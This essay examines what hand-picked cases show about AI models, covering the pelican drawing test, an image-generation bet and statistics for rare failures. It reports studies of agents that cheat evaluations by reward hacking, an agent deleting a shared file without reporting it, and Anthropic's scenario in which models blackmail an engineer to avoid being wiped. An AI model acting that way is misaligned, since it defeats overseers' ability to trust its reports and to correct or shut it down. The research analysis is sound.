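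He gave two other reasons for doubt. First, the best pelicans still looked awful in November 2025, so any such training was not going well. Three months later, however, he was praising pelicans from Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, so that reason no longer held. Second, an OpenAI employee had denied that the company worked to improve its models' SVG art, but the denial covered only OpenAI.

As his main check on the Qwen model, Willison asked for a flamingo on a unicycle, a prompt he had kept secret, and Qwen beat Opus again. This is evidence against the explanation that Qwen was trained on the pelican alone, but it doesn't restore the pelican's value as a guide to general usefulness. Qwen may just have been good at cheerful cartoons, a case-specific skill that can arise without deliberate training.

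A single check of this kind is also hard to interpret when the second drawing is worse. According to *155 posts tagged “pelican-riding-a-bicycle”*, another small Qwen model drew a pelican that Willison called outstanding for a model of its size. Asked for a Virginia opossum on an electric scooter, it drew a cat-like animal on a motorcycle. The developer might have trained it on pelicans, or opossums on scooters might be harder to draw. Telling these explanations apart requires testing how well other models draw both.

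### Castillo's 1,008 drawings

Castillo (2026), in *Are AI labs pelicanmaxxing?*, did this in July 2026 for about $80. He combined eight animals (pelican, flamingo, heron, otter, raccoon, antelope, whale and cat) with six vehicles (bicycle, unicycle, skateboard, scooter, plane and boat). Seven models, each from a different developer, drew each of the 48 combinations three times, for 1,008 pictures in total. Another AI model, GPT-5.6 Luna, rated the animal, the vehicle and the coherence of the action from 1 to 5, and Castillo averaged the three ratings to score each picture.

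The pelican on a bicycle came 42nd out of 48 combinations. Pelicans ranked sixth of the eight animals and bicycles fifth of the six vehicles. These ranks alone don't rule out that developers trained their models for this prompt, since a model could be trained on drawing bicycles and still draw skateboards better. A bicycle needs a frame that reaches both axles, and the judge found a missing or disconnected part in two-thirds of the bicycle pictures.

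Castillo therefore used a regression to adjust for difficulty. In simplified form, it splits each score into

$$\text{score} = D + L + P + B + C + \text{chance}.$$

$D$ is how well the average developer's model draws that combination, and $L$ is how much better or worse than average this developer's model draws in general. $P$ and $B$ are the developer's extra advantages on pelicans and on bicycles, and $C$ is any further advantage when the two appear together. Suppose $D$ is 3.5 for a pelican on a bicycle. If a developer's $L$ is 0.2 and its $P$ and $B$ are 0.1 each, its model's drawing should score 3.9. If it scores 4.5 instead, $C$ is 0.6, and we would suspect that the developer trained its model for that exact drawing.

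Testing seven developers for three kinds of advantage makes 21 tests. Each test's p-value is the probability of getting an estimate at least as far from zero as the observed one if the true advantage is zero. Researchers usually call a result significant when its p-value is below 0.05.

| Advantage | Estimates, in points | Significant results |
|---|---|---|
| Pelicans ($P$) | −0.11 to +0.14 | None |
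| Bicycles ($B$) | −0.18 to +0.27 | One, Gemini 3.5 Flash (+0.27, p = 0.022) |
| Pelican on a bicycle ($C$) | Highest +0.35, GLM-5.2 (p = 0.12) | None |

One significant result is about what chance would produce in 21 tests at the 0.05 level (21 × 0.05 = 1.05). If the tests were independent and no developer had any advantage, at least one p-value as low as Gemini's would appear 37% of the time. A common correction for multiple tests divides 0.05 by 21, which gives a threshold of 0.0024, and Gemini's result is far from meeting it.

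The result is a little harder to dismiss because Gemini comes from Google, the only lab Willison knows to have worked specifically on SVG drawings. But even someone who had decided in advance to test only Google would have run three tests, with a threshold of about 0.017, and 0.022 is still above that.

Castillo also looked for signs of a memorised picture. The pelican on a bicycle was the only one of 48 combinations in which all 21 pictures faced right. But 78% of all pelicans and 81% of all pictures with bicycles also faced right, and two other combinations had 20 of 21 facing right, so one unanimous result among 48 isn't surprising.

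### What the audit could have missed

The audit is good evidence against a large, obvious boost to the pelican by one developer, but much weaker evidence against a small one. On the 1-to-5 scale, the confidence intervals extend about 0.6 points either way on average, so a true boost of 0.6 points would be statistically significant only about half the time.

Castillo used a single judge and didn't check whether it would give the same picture the same score twice. The judge also belongs to the same family as one of the models tested, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra. Any favouritism would do little harm if it raised all of Terra's scores equally, because the regression compares each model's pelicans with that model's other drawings. Random errors in the ratings would do more harm, since they could hide a real boost for pelicans.

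Because the regression measures each developer against the average, it also can't detect preparation that all seven share. If every developer had raised its score for a pelican on a bicycle by half a point, $D$ would rise by half a point and every $P$, $B$ and $C$ would stay the same. The rank of 42nd doesn't rule this out, since the combination might have ranked lower without preparation. Someone could check by giving the same 48 prompts to models released before October 2024, when nobody had a reason to prepare for pelicans.

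### Practising one drawing or all of them

A developer could also train its model on SVG drawings in general. All 48 combinations would then improve together, and the gain would appear in $L$, just as it would if the model were better overall. Castillo admits that he can't detect such training and considers it more plausible than training on pelicans.

There is some evidence for this. In February 2026, Google advertised Gemini 3.1 Pro's improved SVG animation. Willison (2026) reports in *Gemini 3.1 Pro* that Jeff Dean, the head of the Gemini project, then posted a video of a pelican on a bicycle, a frog on a penny-farthing, a giraffe in a tiny car and several similar scenes. Willison had planned to use exactly this kind of drawing to catch cheating.

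This limit is the most important one for anyone who treats the pelican as a bellwether. Nearly everyone who looks at the pelican wants to know whether a new model is better at programming, writing or analysis, rather than at drawing animals on vehicles. Suppose two models are equally good at everything until one developer trains its model on such drawings, raising its scores on all 48 by a full point. Castillo's method would correctly find no special treatment of the pelican. But a reader who chose a programming assistant by its pelican would be misled as much as if the developer had trained the model on that one picture.

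The audit's 47 other drawings resemble the pelican too closely to reveal this, just as the parallel form of Test B was too similar to the original to reveal score inflation in Koretz's school district. Adding more drawings would not help much. *Pelican-bicycle alternatives* (2026), a site that Claude Fable 5.1 built and Tom Gally paid for, collects 30 prompts, such as an octopus at a pipe organ and a giraffe assembling a grandfather clock. These are more varied, but a model trained on SVG drawings would probably do well on them too. A better check would compare a model's drawings with its results on very different tasks.

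Practice on drawings in general might still help with other tasks more than practice on one drawing would. To draw a cyclist, a model has to write valid code, work out where the frame meets the wheels, and put one leg in front of the frame and the other behind it. Diagrams, web pages and three-dimensional models require some of the same skills. Spiesberger and colleagues found such wider gains from programming practice, but not from logic puzzles. Castillo collected only drawings, so his data can't show how far such gains extend to other tasks.

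### A bet on five pictures

A bet can make a hand-chosen test stricter, because two people who disagree fix the cases and the rules in advance. The blogger Scott Alexander made one in June 2022, shortly after OpenAI released its image generator DALL-E 2, and describes it in *Now I Really Won That AI Bet*. DALL-E 2 could draw all the things in a description but often combined them wrongly, for example by putting lipstick on an astronaut instead of on the fox the astronaut was holding. Researchers call the missing skill compositionality, the ability to fit parts together as the description requires.

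Alexander expected ordinary progress to fix this soon. A reader called Vitor replied that the failures went to the heart of what such systems lacked, and that truly solving the problem might take an AI as capable as a person. They bet $100 on five pictures:

1. A stained-glass woman in a library, with a raven on her shoulder and a key in the raven's mouth
2. An oil painting in which a man in a factory looks at a cat in a top hat
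3. Digital art of a child crossing a desert on a llama with a bell on its tail
4. A 3D render of an astronaut in space holding a fox that wears lipstick
5. Pixel art of a farmer in a cathedral holding a red basketball

On 1 June 2025, the best available model would make ten images for each prompt. Alexander would win if, for at least three prompts, one of the ten was correct in every detail. If the bettors disagreed, the writer Gwern would judge.

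Three months later, Alexander announced in *I Won My Three Year AI Progress Bet In Three Months* that he had won. Google's Imagen had drawn the cat, the llama and the basketball to his satisfaction. Imagen blocked images of people, so he had replaced them with robots, and he accepted a robot in a hat as a farmer.

Many readers objected, and Surge AI, a company that has people evaluate AI output, checked the pictures. It first asked its evaluators to guess the prompts from the images, which guarded against people's tendency to see what they expect when they already know the prompt. None mentioned lipstick on the fox, a farmer, or a cathedral. Ten evaluators then judged the pictures against the prompts, and only the cat clearly passed. They split evenly on the best llama, whose "bell" looked to some like a globe. Alexander withdrew his claim and waited.

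| Date | Model | Prompts passed, and who judged |
|---|---|---|
| June 2022 | DALL-E 2 | 0 (Alexander) |
| September 2022 | Imagen | 3 (Alexander), 1 (Surge AI) |
| January 2024 | DALL-E 3 | 2 (Surge AI) |
| December 2024 | Imagen 3 | 3 (Alexander), 4 (a LessWrong post) |
| June 2025 | GPT-4o | 5 (Alexander) |

The LessWrong post *Checking in on Scott's composition image bet with Imagen 3* marked only the raven picture as a failure, while Alexander also marked the fox as one. Winning required three passes, so a disagreement over one or two prompts could decide the bet. GPT-4o's results left much less room for argument because it got every picture right on the first try. Gwern agreed that Alexander had clearly won, though he still had to decide that a ball in a yellowish picture counted as red.

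### What Alexander's win proved

Alexander and Vitor chose the prompts before anyone knew the results, so the bet avoided the mistake of the reporters who admired counties with perfect records. Five prompts were also enough to refute the claim that image generators still couldn't combine such details by 2025.

The pictures could not show why the generators had improved. Vitor had argued that success would need a new kind of system, but the terms of the bet covered only the pictures. If OpenAI had invented a new method, Alexander would have won the money, and Vitor could still have been right that one was needed.

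They also could not show mastery of compositionality, which is how Alexander described the stakes in 2025. He had been more careful in 2022, when he said he didn't want to claim that Imagen had fully mastered it. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, in *Scott Alexander’s Misleading Victory Lap*, accepted that Alexander had won but objected to this larger conclusion. He asked GPT-4o for five characters on a stage, among them a one-armed person, a bear with three heads and a doctor carrying a bicycle with no wheels, and it failed four times in a row. Alexander's own, more complicated picture of a fox with a newspaper, a basketball and a raven also came out slightly wrong.

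Marcus also argued, too strongly, that nobody should conclude anything from prompts that had been public for years, because developers could have trained on them or on many similar pictures. DALL-E 3 failed three of the prompts after they had been public for a year and a half, so publication alone didn't make them easy. Marcus himself found that GPT-4o could draw a new picture much like those in the bet, a nightclub scene in which a scientist balances a red basketball on a blue frisbee. One success is weak evidence, but it suggests that the model hadn't only memorised the five pictures. Real progress and practice on this whole type of picture would explain it equally well. Nobody tested GPT-4o on a set of variants, as Castillo did with the pelican, so its score on the five prompts doesn't show which explanation is right.

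### Applying the four kinds of claim

Both tests are best at showing that a model can do something at all, since one good pelican is enough for that.

They are much worse at showing how often a model succeeds. The bet counted the best of ten images for each prompt, so a model with a 10% chance of getting any one image right would have a $1 - 0.9^{10}$, or 65%, chance of passing each prompt. It would pass at least three of the five prompts about 77% of the time, even though nine in ten of its images were wrong. Google's Parti got two prompts right in 2022 and a third on its eleventh image, which was too late to count. GPT-4o's five successes on the first try are stronger evidence, but a model that gets 80% of such pictures right would also get all five right about a third of the time.

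The pelican test has the same weakness when people look at one drawing per model. Castillo, who used a larger set, had to repeat 11 requests, about 1% of all attempts, because the model returned no usable picture. A single drawing would rarely reveal this kind of failure.

The pelican test can help decide which of two models is better only over a certain range of ability. Willison drew pelicans with 21 compressed versions of a small IBM model, ranging from 1.2 to 6.34 gigabytes, and found no relation between size and quality because all the drawings were terrible. Among better models, the test can reveal large differences but not small ones. In *161 posts tagged “pelican-riding-a-bicycle”*, Willison ranked the drawings of three Gemini 4 models, with Carbon first, Neon second and Hydrogen third. On the broad index that Google cited at Neon's launch, Carbon scored 60, Neon 61 and Hydrogen 54.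 His ranking matched the index in putting Hydrogen last but reversed Carbon and Neon, which were nearly tied. All three models also came from one company, which probably trained them on drawings in similar ways. Comparisons across companies can be much less reliable, as the contest between Qwen and Opus shows.

Both tests give better evidence of improvement over time, at least in drawing. Models at first passed none of the five prompts and later passed all five, and even Marcus found GPT-4o markedly better than DALL-E 2 on his own prompts. But a fixed prompt stops showing progress once models handle it well. In late 2026, Willison noted that Google's pelicans had all been great for a while. He now also asks new models for an animation in which the city of Yonkers stands up as a giant robot and stomps around New York.

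## What a few cases can show about AI failures, and what fixing them shows

A single blunder proves that a model can fail, but not how often it does. Someone who gets a bad drawing of a pelican can ask for another, but other failures matter even when they are very rare. If a model gives a dangerous answer once in 10,000 conversations and people hold a million conversations with it every day, it will give 100 such answers a day. People who test for failures are therefore often looking for rare events.

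With enough attempts, people can make almost any model fail. The security company Gray Swan runs public competitions in which people try to make models break their rules. In results listed in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, 4,508 people made 5.7 million attempts, and 157,308 attempts (2.8%) succeeded. A critic could fill a book with real failures from these competitions, but they would come from a small share of the attempts. The 2.8% success rate also doesn't show how often ordinary users would see a failure, because they aren't trying to cause one.

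### What a run of passes rules out

Suppose a tester draws $n$ cases at random and the model passes them all. If the model's true failure rate is $p$, the chance of this is $(1-p)^n$. The tester can rule out any failure rate that would make such a clean result less than 5% likely. The highest rate that remains is the solution of $(1-p)^n = 0.05$, which is

$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n}.$$

For more than about 30 cases, this is close to $3/n$.

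| Random cases, all passed | Highest failure rate that still fits |
|---|---|
| 5 | 45% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

A model that passes all ten test cases may still fail a quarter of the time. If it passes all 300 of a larger set, the upper limit on its failure rate is 1%, but even one failure among the 300 raises that limit to about 1.6%.

Hand-picked cases give no such limit, however many there are. The formula works because each random case has the same chance, $p$, of revealing a failure. If a tester picks 300 requests in English, a model could pass them all and still fail every request in Swahili. Its failure rate would depend on how many of its users write in Swahili, which the 300 passes don't measure.

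If testers deliberately pick hard cases, the limits in the table still hold as long as each case is at least as likely to cause a failure as a random one, and the true rate is probably lower. But to pick such cases, testers have to know where the model is weak, and people's sense of difficulty can mislead them. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's First Exam*, compared people and models on simple questions written to make models fail. Across 19 kinds of question, models tended to do worst on the kinds that people did best on. People did worst on logical deduction, which the models almost always solved, while counting objects in pictures was among the easiest kinds for people and among the hardest for models.

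### Do failures follow general ability?

Models' scores on different benchmarks tend to rise and fall together. If failure rates did the same, a buyer could use a few benchmark scores to predict how often a model would mislead or cheat. Such scores probably do predict how often a model makes mistakes because a task is too hard for it. Guessing and cheating are less predictable, because they also depend on what a model does when it can't complete a task honestly.

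Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* measures guessing with factual questions in fields such as law, health and software. Its "hallucination rate" is

$$h = \frac{\text{wrong answers}}{\text{wrong answers} + \text{partial answers} + \text{questions not attempted}}.$$

The rate is the share of the questions a model didn't get right that it answered wrongly instead of admitting that it didn't know. The lowest rate is 4%, for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and Gemini 4 Argon. The next lowest is 8%, for LFM3-1.7B, a tiny model. Claude Fable 5.2 answers the most questions correctly, 79%, but its guessing rate is roughly 57%. Its net score, the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, is 67, so it answered about 12% of all questions wrongly, out of the 21% it didn't get right.

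The guessing rate can also change a lot while general ability stays about the same. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that it fell from 92% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for GPT-6 Astra, while accuracy rose only modestly. In a passage that Willison quotes, Artificial Analysis placed the two models next to each other on its index of general intelligence. Guessing may vary separately from ability because developers can choose how much to discourage it. Artificial Analysis (2025) argued that most tests reward right answers without penalising wrong ones, which encourages laboratories to build models that attempt every question.

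A low guessing rate doesn't necessarily make a model more useful. For example, a model that answers 10% of the questions correctly and guesses on 8% of the rest gives only about 7 wrong answers per hundred questions, compared with Fable's 12, but it leaves about 83 without a full answer.

Evidence about cheating is more mixed. An agent cheats, or "hacks its reward", when it takes a shortcut that satisfies the scoring system without doing the job properly, such as looking up the solution to a test. The UK government's AI Security Institute reports in *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* that it found cheating in all its tests of what models can do. In its tests of hacking skills, with 475 runs per model, the cheating rates were 14.1% for GPT-5.4, 11.4% for GPT-5.5 and 12.6% for GPT-5.6 Sol, according to The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*.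 Chance could explain these differences, so successive models seem to have cheated about equally often. CyberScoop reports that the institute found no relation between cheating and capability, and that its researchers blame training methods instead.

Gray Swan's cheating rates appear to have some relation to the share of simple questions in Humanity's First Exam that each model failed on a single try. The table lists both.

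| Model | Runs in which the agent cheated | Simple questions failed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% | 2.2% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% | 2.7% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% | 6.6% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% | 8.8% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% | 3.2% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% | 7.5% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% | 12.9% |

The models that failed fewer simple questions usually cheated less. But Gemini 4 Neon failed fewer than either Claude model and cheated about twice as often. Gemini 4 Hydrogen failed slightly fewer than Claude Opus 5.5 and cheated more than four times as often. Among these seven models, a model's developer predicts its cheating at least as well as its ability does.

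### What 25 scenarios can support

Gray Swan's cheating rates are averages over 25 scenarios that its researchers wrote. Faisal (2026) reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* that the scenarios cover 11 environments and that the company repeats each variant five times. In one example, an agent had to free up storage that several teams shared. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, then finished without reporting the deletion.

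That single run proves that an agent can do this. The whole set also supports the claim that models differ greatly on these scenarios, since luck can't plausibly explain a gap between 0.8% and 62.8%. Comparisons between models with similar rates are much less certain. The confidence interval for Claude Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2% to 7.8%, so its true rate on such scenarios could be close to GPT-6.2 Sol's 1.1% or Gemini 4 Neon's 8.0%.

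An average also may not show where the cheating happens. An agent with a rate of 0.8% might have cheated in a fifth of its runs of one scenario and never in the other 24. Someone whose work resembled that scenario would have good reason to worry.

Even a perfect result would leave a lot of doubt. Suppose an agent ran 25 scenarios five times each and never cheated. If these were 125 separate random cases, the upper limit on its cheating rate would be about 2.4%. But an agent may well behave the same way each time it meets the same scenario, which would leave only 25 separate cases and raise the limit to about 11%. Both limits hold only if the scenarios are a random sample. Gray Swan's researchers chose what to write by judgement, so even a perfect result on their scenarios couldn't set a limit on how often the agent would cheat in ordinary work.

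Other studies show how much a cheating rate depends on the tasks and on how thoroughly researchers check for cheating. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) audited 1,518 runs by 22 models on 23 hacking tasks and found that cheating accounted for 37.1% of passes under the ordinary instructions. An earlier study had found cheating in 3.4% of successful runs, and the US standards agency NIST had found it in 0.3% of the logs from a similar benchmark. NIST's figure isn't directly comparable because it is a share of all logs, not just successful ones. NIST also warned that its figures show what its tool detected and are not an absolute claim about any model.

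The same agents can also behave very differently when they work with others. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports experiments with 20,111 agents, in which agents that rarely cheated alone cheated 94% of the time after seeing a teammate's cheat accepted. A company that finds a low rate of cheating among agents working alone may therefore learn little about how often agents that share their work will cheat.

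A low rate of one kind of failure also doesn't predict low rates of others. Faisal reports that Google's newest Gemini models, which cheated more than OpenAI's and Anthropic's, were among the best at resisting indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material an agent reads.

### Questions chosen because models got them wrong

Humanity's First Exam measures how reliably models answer questions that most people find easy. One question shows a picture of coffee mugs and asks how many of those in front have no steam rising from them. Kelly and colleagues, who work at Google, built the set in four steps:

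1. They collected blunders that people had shared widely on social media and worked out which simple skills the models lacked.
2. They wrote new questions for each skill, and kept one only if at least one of five models failed it at least once in four tries.
3. They wrote variants of each question by changing details such as names or layout, and kept a variant only if at least one of seven models failed it.
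4. They removed questions that fewer than three of four people could solve, along with any that were ambiguous.

This left 136 families of four questions, or 544 in total. The five most reliable of 18 models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. Kelly and colleagues also calculated how often a model would answer all four questions in a family correctly four times each, or 16 correct answers in a row. For the same five models, the average was 85.8% of families.

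If a model's mistakes fell at random, a success rate of 97% per answer would produce 16 correct answers out of 16 only 61% of the time ($0.97^{16}$). The actual figure is much higher because the mistakes cluster. A model may fail one question almost every time and answer hundreds of others correctly every time. Kelly and colleagues ran each of 18 models six times, and on average about half of the shortfall came from questions that a model failed in all six runs, with the rest from questions it sometimes got right.

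The 96% to 98% matters to someone who asks one question, while the consistency score matters to a company that automates a task and runs it all day. The requirement of 16 correct answers is arbitrary, and requiring 100 would give the same models a lower score.

Selecting questions on past failures affects what both scores represent. Suppose there are 10,000 simple questions, and an old model always fails the same 100 of them. A tester makes an exam from those 100. A new model then passes 95 of them but fails 20 others that the old model could answer:

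| | Exam of 100 questions | All 10,000 questions |
|---|---|---|
| Old model's failure rate | 100% | 1% |
| New model's failure rate | 5% | 0.25% |

The exam makes the new model's failure rate look 20 times as high as it is, and makes the improvement look very large. It also misses the 20 new failures, because the old model answered those questions correctly. A set like this is good for checking whether old weaknesses remain, but poor for estimating how often a model fails or finding new failures.

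Kelly and colleagues say that their set measures reliability on questions selected to expose blind spots, not on a uniform sample of everyday questions. They add that 16 of the 18 models came out after the questions had been collected, so those models were not used to select them. But later models may share weaknesses with earlier ones from the same developer. Of the seven models that Kelly and colleagues used to select variants, three came from Google, three from Anthropic and only one from OpenAI. This could have given an advantage to OpenAI's newer models, which took the top two places. Nobody has measured whether this effect exists or how large it is.

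### Choosing each case in the light of the last

Many testers choose their cases as they go, trying more of whatever the model struggles with. This finds failures efficiently, but it makes the usual statistics unreliable. If someone recalculates an ordinary p-value after every case and stops as soon as it is low enough, they will eventually report a weakness in a model that has none.

*Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (Zhou, Vossler and colleagues, 2026) shows that such testers can still reach valid conclusions about certain claims, such as a claim that the model has no serious weak spot. For example, a developer might claim that the model succeeds at least 90% of the time in every group of cases that makes up at least 5% of its use. The testers can't reach valid conclusions about average performance, because they deliberately look for failures.

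The method treats the test as a series of bets against this claim. Before each case, the tester names any group, in the light of everything seen so far, and then draws one case from that group at random. Suppose the tester starts with \$1 and bets that the true success rate is only 70%. After each case, the money changes as follows:

- If the model passes, the money is multiplied by $0.7/0.9$, or about 0.78.
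- If the model fails, it is multiplied by $0.3/0.1$, or 3.

If the group's true success rate is exactly 90%, the average multiplier is

$$0.9 \times \frac{0.7}{0.9} + 0.1 \times \frac{0.3}{0.1} = 0.7 + 0.3 = 1.$$

At any higher success rate, the average multiplier is below 1. So if the developer's claim is true, the tester can't expect to make money, whichever groups they choose and whenever they stop. The chance that the money ever reaches \$20 is then at most one in 20. A tester who reaches \$20 can therefore reject the claim with the usual 5% risk of error. Four failures in nine cases would be enough to get there, since $3^4 \times (0.7/0.9)^5$ is about 23.

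Zhou and colleagues tried this on a system that extracts facts about patients' lives, such as their housing, from doctors' notes. The system agreed with human readers 88% of the time overall, but its accuracy ranged from 58% to 100% across 28 categories. The automated tester was not given each case's category, but it learned from the text to concentrate on the weak categories, and it found weak spots with fewer cases than testers with fixed plans. In some of their experiments, about 20 cases were enough to reach a conclusion.

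As in Neyman's sampling method, people use judgement to choose where to look, then pick cases there at random. Those who write the cases themselves usually skip the random draw. If the model fails on their cases, this shows only that it can fail, not that it is weak on any sizeable part of its work.

When the tester finds nothing, the conclusion is weaker. Zhou and colleagues let testers declare that a model has passed their particular audit only after using up a search budget set in advance. A pass rules out serious weak spots only if the tester's search method would eventually find any that exist. In their experiments, testers who spread their cases evenly over known groups often passed systems that the researchers had built with a weakness.

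### Fixing the case or fixing the cause

After a model's blunder becomes famous, people try the same question on the next model, which often gets it right. The developer may have trained the model on that exact question or on others like it, or may have removed whatever caused the mistake. Any of these can lead to a correct answer. To tell them apart, a tester can try near variants, which change details such as names and numbers, and then distant variants, which look different but which the model should also get wrong if the original cause remains.

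Suppose a model always fails the famous question, fails 30% of its near variants, and fails 10% of the distant ones. The failure rates after each kind of repair might be:

| | Before | After training on the question | After practising similar ones | After removing the cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Famous question | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Near variants | 30% | 30% | 5% | 5% |
| Distant variants | 10% | 10% | 10% | 2% |

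The "before" column is essential because a model that fails a question may already pass its near variants. In Humanity's First Exam, when one of the 12 most reliable models failed in a family of four questions, all its failures were on a single question 61% to 85% of the time, depending on the model. In one family, 15 of the 18 models failed the same question, usually repeatedly, and almost never failed the other three. If a developer trained a model on that one question, the model would pass all four, and the developer could easily conclude, wrongly, that the repair had carried over to the other three.

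A fix can also change the form a failure takes. Kouremetis added instructions that told models not to cheat, then made the instructions stricter. The cheating rate fell from 33.0% to 8.5%, but some of the remaining cheating shifted from searching the web for answers to probing the test's own software. A tester who checked only for web searches would therefore have overestimated the improvement. For four models, the instructions sometimes increased cheating.

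### Published lists of blunders

In August 2020, Gary Marcus and the computer scientist Ernest Davis published a list of mistakes by OpenAI's GPT-3 in *MIT Technology Review*. One prompt described a thirsty person who pours a glass of cranberry juice, adds a teaspoon of grape juice and drinks it. GPT-3 continued the story by writing that the person was now dead. Marcus and Davis took such mistakes as evidence that the model did not understand the world it wrote about, and that larger models of the same kind would not either.

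They had designed their prompts to be difficult and dropped those that a game built on GPT-3 answered sensibly, so they warned that the number of successes and failures in their full list meant little. Like Humanity's First Exam, the list could show that a weakness existed but not how common it was.

Scott Alexander replied in a 2022 post, *My Bet: AI Size Solves Flubs*. He pointed out that GPT-3 had correctly answered many of the questions Marcus had used to show GPT-2's failures, and that a newer version of GPT-3 now correctly answered many from the 2020 list. He expected this to continue as models grew, so he took a blunder to show the limits of one model and not of the whole approach. Marcus maintained that the underlying problem remained, since people could easily find new blunders.

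Retesting the published prompts could not settle the disagreement, because by 2022 they had been online for two years and a developer could have trained on them, deliberately or not. New questions that test similar skills are much better evidence, and Humanity's First Exam contains many. The nine most reliable models each answered correctly in all 16 runs for 83% to 97% of the text-only question families, even though each question had been missed by at least one model a few months earlier. Fixing individual mistakes can't easily explain this result, which supports Alexander's prediction that such mistakes would become rare.

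When Kelly and colleagues made Google's Gemini 3.6 Flash answer without reasoning first, the share of families in which it got every run right fell from 44.7% to 8.0%. The model was the same size in both tests, so at least part of the progress since 2020 probably came from letting models work through a problem before answering, rather than from making them larger.

Marcus was right that new blunders would still be easy to find. In mid-2026, Kelly and colleagues wrote 321 simple questions, each of which at least one of five recent models got wrong. In 8% of the wrong answers, the model answered a familiar version of the question instead of the one asked, for example by giving the textbook answer to a riddle with an altered condition. Learning the answer to a famous question can therefore cause a new mistake when someone changes the question.

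### Anthropic's blackmail scenario

In 2025, Anthropic published a set of fictional tests in which a model could protect itself or its goals by doing something unethical. In the best-known one, the model reads a company's emails and discovers that an engineer called Kyle is about to wipe it and is having an affair. Some models, including Anthropic's Claude 4, tried to blackmail him. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic tried to fix this and how far the fixes carried over.

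Researchers measured how often Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in three scenarios, which involved blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime. They first tried the obvious remedy, training the model on about 10,000 examples in which an AI faced a similar temptation and resisted it. They then tried examples in which the AI also explained why the unethical option was wrong. In a third kind of example, a person rather than the AI faced an ethical dilemma, and the AI gave them thoughtful advice.

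| Training added to Claude Sonnet 4 | Average rate of misbehaviour in the three scenarios |
|---|---|
| None | 22% |
| Similar scenarios, AI resists | 15% |
| Similar scenarios, AI resists and explains why | about 3% |
| The same, with nearly three times as much text | about 1% |
| Advice to people facing dilemmas | about 1% |

The last two rows look equally good, although the advice training used a twenty-eighth as much text. But training on similar scenarios did not reduce misbehaviour in separate automated tests that covered other situations. The model trained on advice did better in a version of those tests. Kutasov and colleagues conclude that training on close copies of a test is risky, because it makes misbehaviour harder to detect without making it much less common.

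Anthropic's released models show the same difference. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was trained on scenarios similar to the tests, and its blackmail rate was near zero. But in situations far from that training, it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which was not trained on such scenarios. The Next Web (2026) reports that every Claude model since Haiku 4.5, released in October 2025, has scored zero on the tests. Haiku 4.5 was also trained on similar scenarios, so its zero is weaker evidence of good behaviour elsewhere than Opus 4.5's.

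To find the cause, Kutasov and colleagues changed one suspected factor at a time. They came to believe that Claude 4's safety training had a gap: it consisted almost entirely of ordinary chats, with no examples of an AI acting on its own with software tools. In such unfamiliar situations, they suggest, the model fell back on what it had learned from fiction about how an AI behaves. Three results support this:

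- The model misbehaved more in a version of the sabotage scenario that gave the AI a name other than Claude.
- Adding descriptions of tools to the training chats reduced misbehaviour faster, even though the model never needed the tools.
- Training on documents about Claude's intended character, together with stories about well-behaved AIs, cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, although the stories were not written about blackmail.

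In the third result, the model blackmailed much more often than it did after training on similar scenarios. The third result is still better evidence about the cause, because the model could not have learned the right response from close copies of the test.

Models may recognise well-known tests and behave differently in them than elsewhere. Kutasov and colleagues reduced this problem by experimenting mainly on models whose initial training had ended before Anthropic published the scenarios. Researchers can't do this with newer models, whose training data may include years of discussion about the blackmail test.

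Distant tests can miss failures too. Kutasov and colleagues write that Opus 4.5's score of zero doesn't guarantee that it is safe in every situation. Anthropic later explored new simulated workplaces and found four other kinds of failure, including agents that altered records, hid a change to a program or mislabelled a transcript. These failures may have separate causes, so they don't prove that the fix for blackmail failed. But nobody could have predicted them from a model's score on the blackmail scenario, whether 65% or zero.

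## Ways to keep chosen cases representative, and what each costs

An evaluator can't stop developers from preparing for a test, but can choose and handle the cases so that preparation distorts the results less. Some methods hide the cases from developers or make knowing them less useful. Others measure how much preparation inflates scores, or make the inflation equal for every model. The main drawback is the human work of writing cases and marking answers.

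### Keeping the cases secret

Developers can't train a model on test cases they have never seen. But many models run only on their developers' computers, so testing one means sending its developer the questions, though not the answers.

The eleven mathematicians who started First Proof, a project that tests AI on unpublished research problems, met this difficulty when they tried out their first questions. They switched off the option that lets companies train on users' chats, but Google still kept the queries for 3 days and OpenAI for 30, according to *First Proof* (Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues, 2026). They read the terms of service as allowing Google to keep a chat for up to three years if a human reviewer had looked at it.

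For the next set of problems, the organisers tested the questions only on models available through a service that retained no data. *First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) reports that these models solved none of the ten. ChatGPT 5.5 Pro wasn't available on those terms, so the organisers couldn't check in advance whether the problems were easy for it. It later solved five of them.

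Some developers may also have access to cases that are kept secret from the public. OpenAI funded FrontierMath, a set of several hundred unpublished mathematics problems, and has access to some of the problems and solutions. If one developer can see the cases and its rivals can't, rankings could be less accurate than if everyone had seen them, because unequal preparation distorts rankings.

Repeated scoring can reveal answers too. Suppose a developer has found an evaluator's 100 yes-or-no questions in its logs, and the evaluator reports only the total score. The developer can submit a full set of answers, then change one answer at a time and see whether the score goes up or down. After 101 submissions it knows every answer. A real developer is unlikely to do this so directly, but one that submits many versions of a model and keeps the best uses the same information more slowly. Evaluators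 can reveal less by scoring each model once and rounding the result.

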